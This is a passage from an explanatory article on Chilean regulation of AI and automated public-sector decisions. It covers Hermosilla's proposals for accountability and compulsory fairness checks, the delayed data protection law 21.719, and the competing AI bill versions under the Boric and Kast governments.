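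Hermosilla presented this as a way to support responsible AI, and her figures suggest another reason to start there. Only 53% of the systems in the lab's repository were declared to be AI, so a law limited to AI could miss many of the others, while data protection rights apply whenever software processes personal data. Those rights also cover private companies, which don't have to answer requests under the access to information law the way ministries do.

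The duty to disclose makes the other rights usable, since people must first know that software was involved. The right to object is weaker when software only advises an official. An agency could then argue that the right doesn't apply because the official made the decision, even if officials almost always follow the software's advice. How much protection people get will depend on how the regulator and the courts treat such cases.

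### Who should answer for the effects

Hermosilla also argued that regulation should be based on accountability, with organisations that deploy AI taking responsibility for its effects on people. This matters in the public sector because private suppliers build most of the systems. Without a clear rule, an agency can blame the supplier, and the supplier can say that the agency chose how to use the product. Staff may also leave without recording how a system works.

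An organisation can't take responsibility for harm it has never looked for, so Hermosilla called it essential to identify and reduce the risks. She ended with six headings for doing this while a project is still being planned: proportionality, social licence, transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and responsibility. Social licence means public acceptance. A legal and accurate model can still lack it, for example if people learn that a benefits agency is looking for fraud with data they gave to a clinic.

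She also wanted tests and reviews in sectors that already have safety regulations. She didn't name any sectors, but medical devices are an obvious candidate.

### Compulsory fairness checks

The demand with the most practical consequences was to make statistical fairness measurement compulsory for any use of AI that affects people. Hermosilla agreed with Claudia López, of CENIA and the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María, that there was evidence that some AI systems systematically harm more vulnerable groups. Overall accuracy can hide such harm, as in the hypothetical pension example, and if checks are voluntary, an organisation can decide not to run one that might embarrass it.

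The proposal doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a gap would be unacceptable. A law could require organisations to publish the results and leave the judgement to others, or it could set limits for each type of decision. A publication requirement is easier to introduce, but an agency could then report a large gap and keep using the model.

Fairness checks can also conflict with data protection. To compare error rates between groups, a team must know which group each person belongs to. Most public records include sex, but an agency may have no information on disability or ethnicity, and privacy law discourages collecting sensitive data without a good reason. If Congress made the checks compulsory, it would have to say when an agency could collect such data for them and who could see it.

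Hermosilla also shared López's view that any AI commission should have resources and be interdisciplinary. The slides don't include a reason, but one may be that a commission of lawyers alone would struggle to check an error rate, while engineers alone might not notice that an agency had no legal authority to use a system. Without money for staff, the commission would also have to rely on what organisations said about themselves.

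### The cost to small firms

The usual objection to detailed rules is that start-ups and small firms can't pay for lawyers and audits as large companies can. Kenneth Daniels, chief executive of the security company Widefense, made a similar point about data protection in 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). He said compliance adds a layer to a large company's complex system, but for a small company the effort is out of proportion to what it can manage. He also warned that extra time would be wasted if companies used it to relax.

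Hermosilla didn't address this objection in her slides. Some of her lab's work partly answers it, since its free tools make the checks cheaper and companies did bid in its pilot tenders. But those bids are weak evidence about the companies that didn't bid, and using the tools still requires paid staff time.

Her focus on organisations that use AI could also help small suppliers, because a ministry buying a model would share the work of checking it. It would help a small firm less if the firm used the model itself, for instance to screen job applicants. The phrase "any use with impact on people" is broad enough to cover both that firm and a national benefits agency. A sensible law would require more testing where the possible harm is greater, with a short check for small effects and a full study where someone could lose their income.

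### The data protection law

Congress passed the data protection reform in 2024 as Law 21.719, which was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The law also created an agency to enforce it. Marusic (2026) reports in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that the agency should have been running by 1 June 2026 at the latest, but still didn't exist in August. People worried about small firms wanted more time, and associations of large companies also called for a postponement, arguing that they lacked legal certainty without the agency.

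Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that the Senate's constitution committee unanimously backed a delay in principle that October. The bill would give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the agency time to write its rules, without changing the law's substantive obligations. It would also expand the agency's board from three members to five.

The committee was considering a start date in December 2027, but Congress chose 15 October 2027, as 24 Horas reported. According to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), the bill was ready to become law by 19 November and provided for the board to be appointed early. The government expects the agency to explain how it will apply the law before the new start date.

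Under that timetable, the reform that Hermosilla asked deputies to put first will take effect one day short of four years after she spoke to them. There is a reasonable case for the delay, because organisations need guidance to follow and people need somewhere to complain. But a public body doesn't need a regulator's guidance to tell people that it uses software to make decisions about them. Congress could have let that duty start on time and postponed the more technical ones.

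### The AI bill

The AI bill has changed direction. The original proposal dates from 2023, according to *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026). The version before the Senate follows the European Union's approach, which places more obligations on those who develop or use systems that can do more harm.

CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) describes a bill that sets four levels of risk for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. The bill would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, real-time remote biometric recognition in public places. It would strictly limit AI in education, employment, health and public order. A new authority would audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units (about 1.46 billion pesos, or US$1.4 million, in early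 December 2026).

This version has much in common with Hermosilla's recommendations. It makes both users and developers responsible and gives an authority the power to check them, although CNN Chile doesn't mention compulsory fairness measurement.

President José Antonio Kast's government wants a different law from the one proposed in the bill it inherited from Gabriel Boric's government. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the inherited bill "incongruous", according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She objected to its European emphasis on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. The government looked instead to the United States and Singapore, where policy aims to encourage investment and innovation.

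In an interview with Gómez (*Ximena Lincolao*, 2026), the minister called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma and said that fear paralyses. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment but was counting on training to help. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) adds that she planned to drop the risk categories and wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation at every level. Experts who spoke to Corvalán said the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

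In late August the government was expected to send its replacement text within days. The Senate's science committee was still waiting in November, so it unanimously approved the existing bill in principle and cleared it for the full Senate. The replacement reached Congress on 4 December, the provisional deadline for amendments.

Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe the substitute amendment to the AI bill as a framework law that would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation. It focuses strongly on the state and leaves sanctions to general and sector-specific laws. Minister Lincolao said it "enshrines the freedom to innovate". Questions about copyrighted works and tax incentives have yet to be debated.

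The replacement could still satisfy part of Hermosilla's argument about accountability, since organisations can be held accountable for harm under consumer, health or privacy laws as well as under an AI law. But those laws have to be in force and cover the harm. The data protection law is the obvious one for many automated decisions, and Congress has just voted to delay it. If the Senate accepts the government's text, much of the protection Hermosilla asked for will depend on the new data agency. Her view of the replacement is not known.

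### Her current work

Hermosilla still directed GobLab UAI in February 2026, when she gave her presentation on algorithmic transparency and the right to information. There she announced a project called "Plataforma Algoritmos Públicos: Hacia una IA Generativa Responsable y Ética" ("Public Algorithms Platform: Towards Responsible and Ethical Generative AI"). It runs from November 2025 to November 2027 and will extend the scope and functions of the lab's three free tools. The slides don't list the new functions.

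Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is harder to check for fairness with existing methods. Comparing results between groups is fairly simple when a model predicts whether someone will collect a pension and the agency later finds out. A chatbot that answers questions about pensions may give a different answer each time, and an answer can be correct but too vague to help. To test it, a team might phrase the same question the way people with different levels of schooling would and have reviewers score the answers.

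Such a system is also harder to describe to the public. An agency that rents a general-purpose model may know little about its training data, and the supplier may change the model during the contract, so a transparency sheet completed at launch could soon be out of date. The sheet would need to record which version the agency uses, what instructions the agency has given the model, and whether an official reads the answers before they reach the public.
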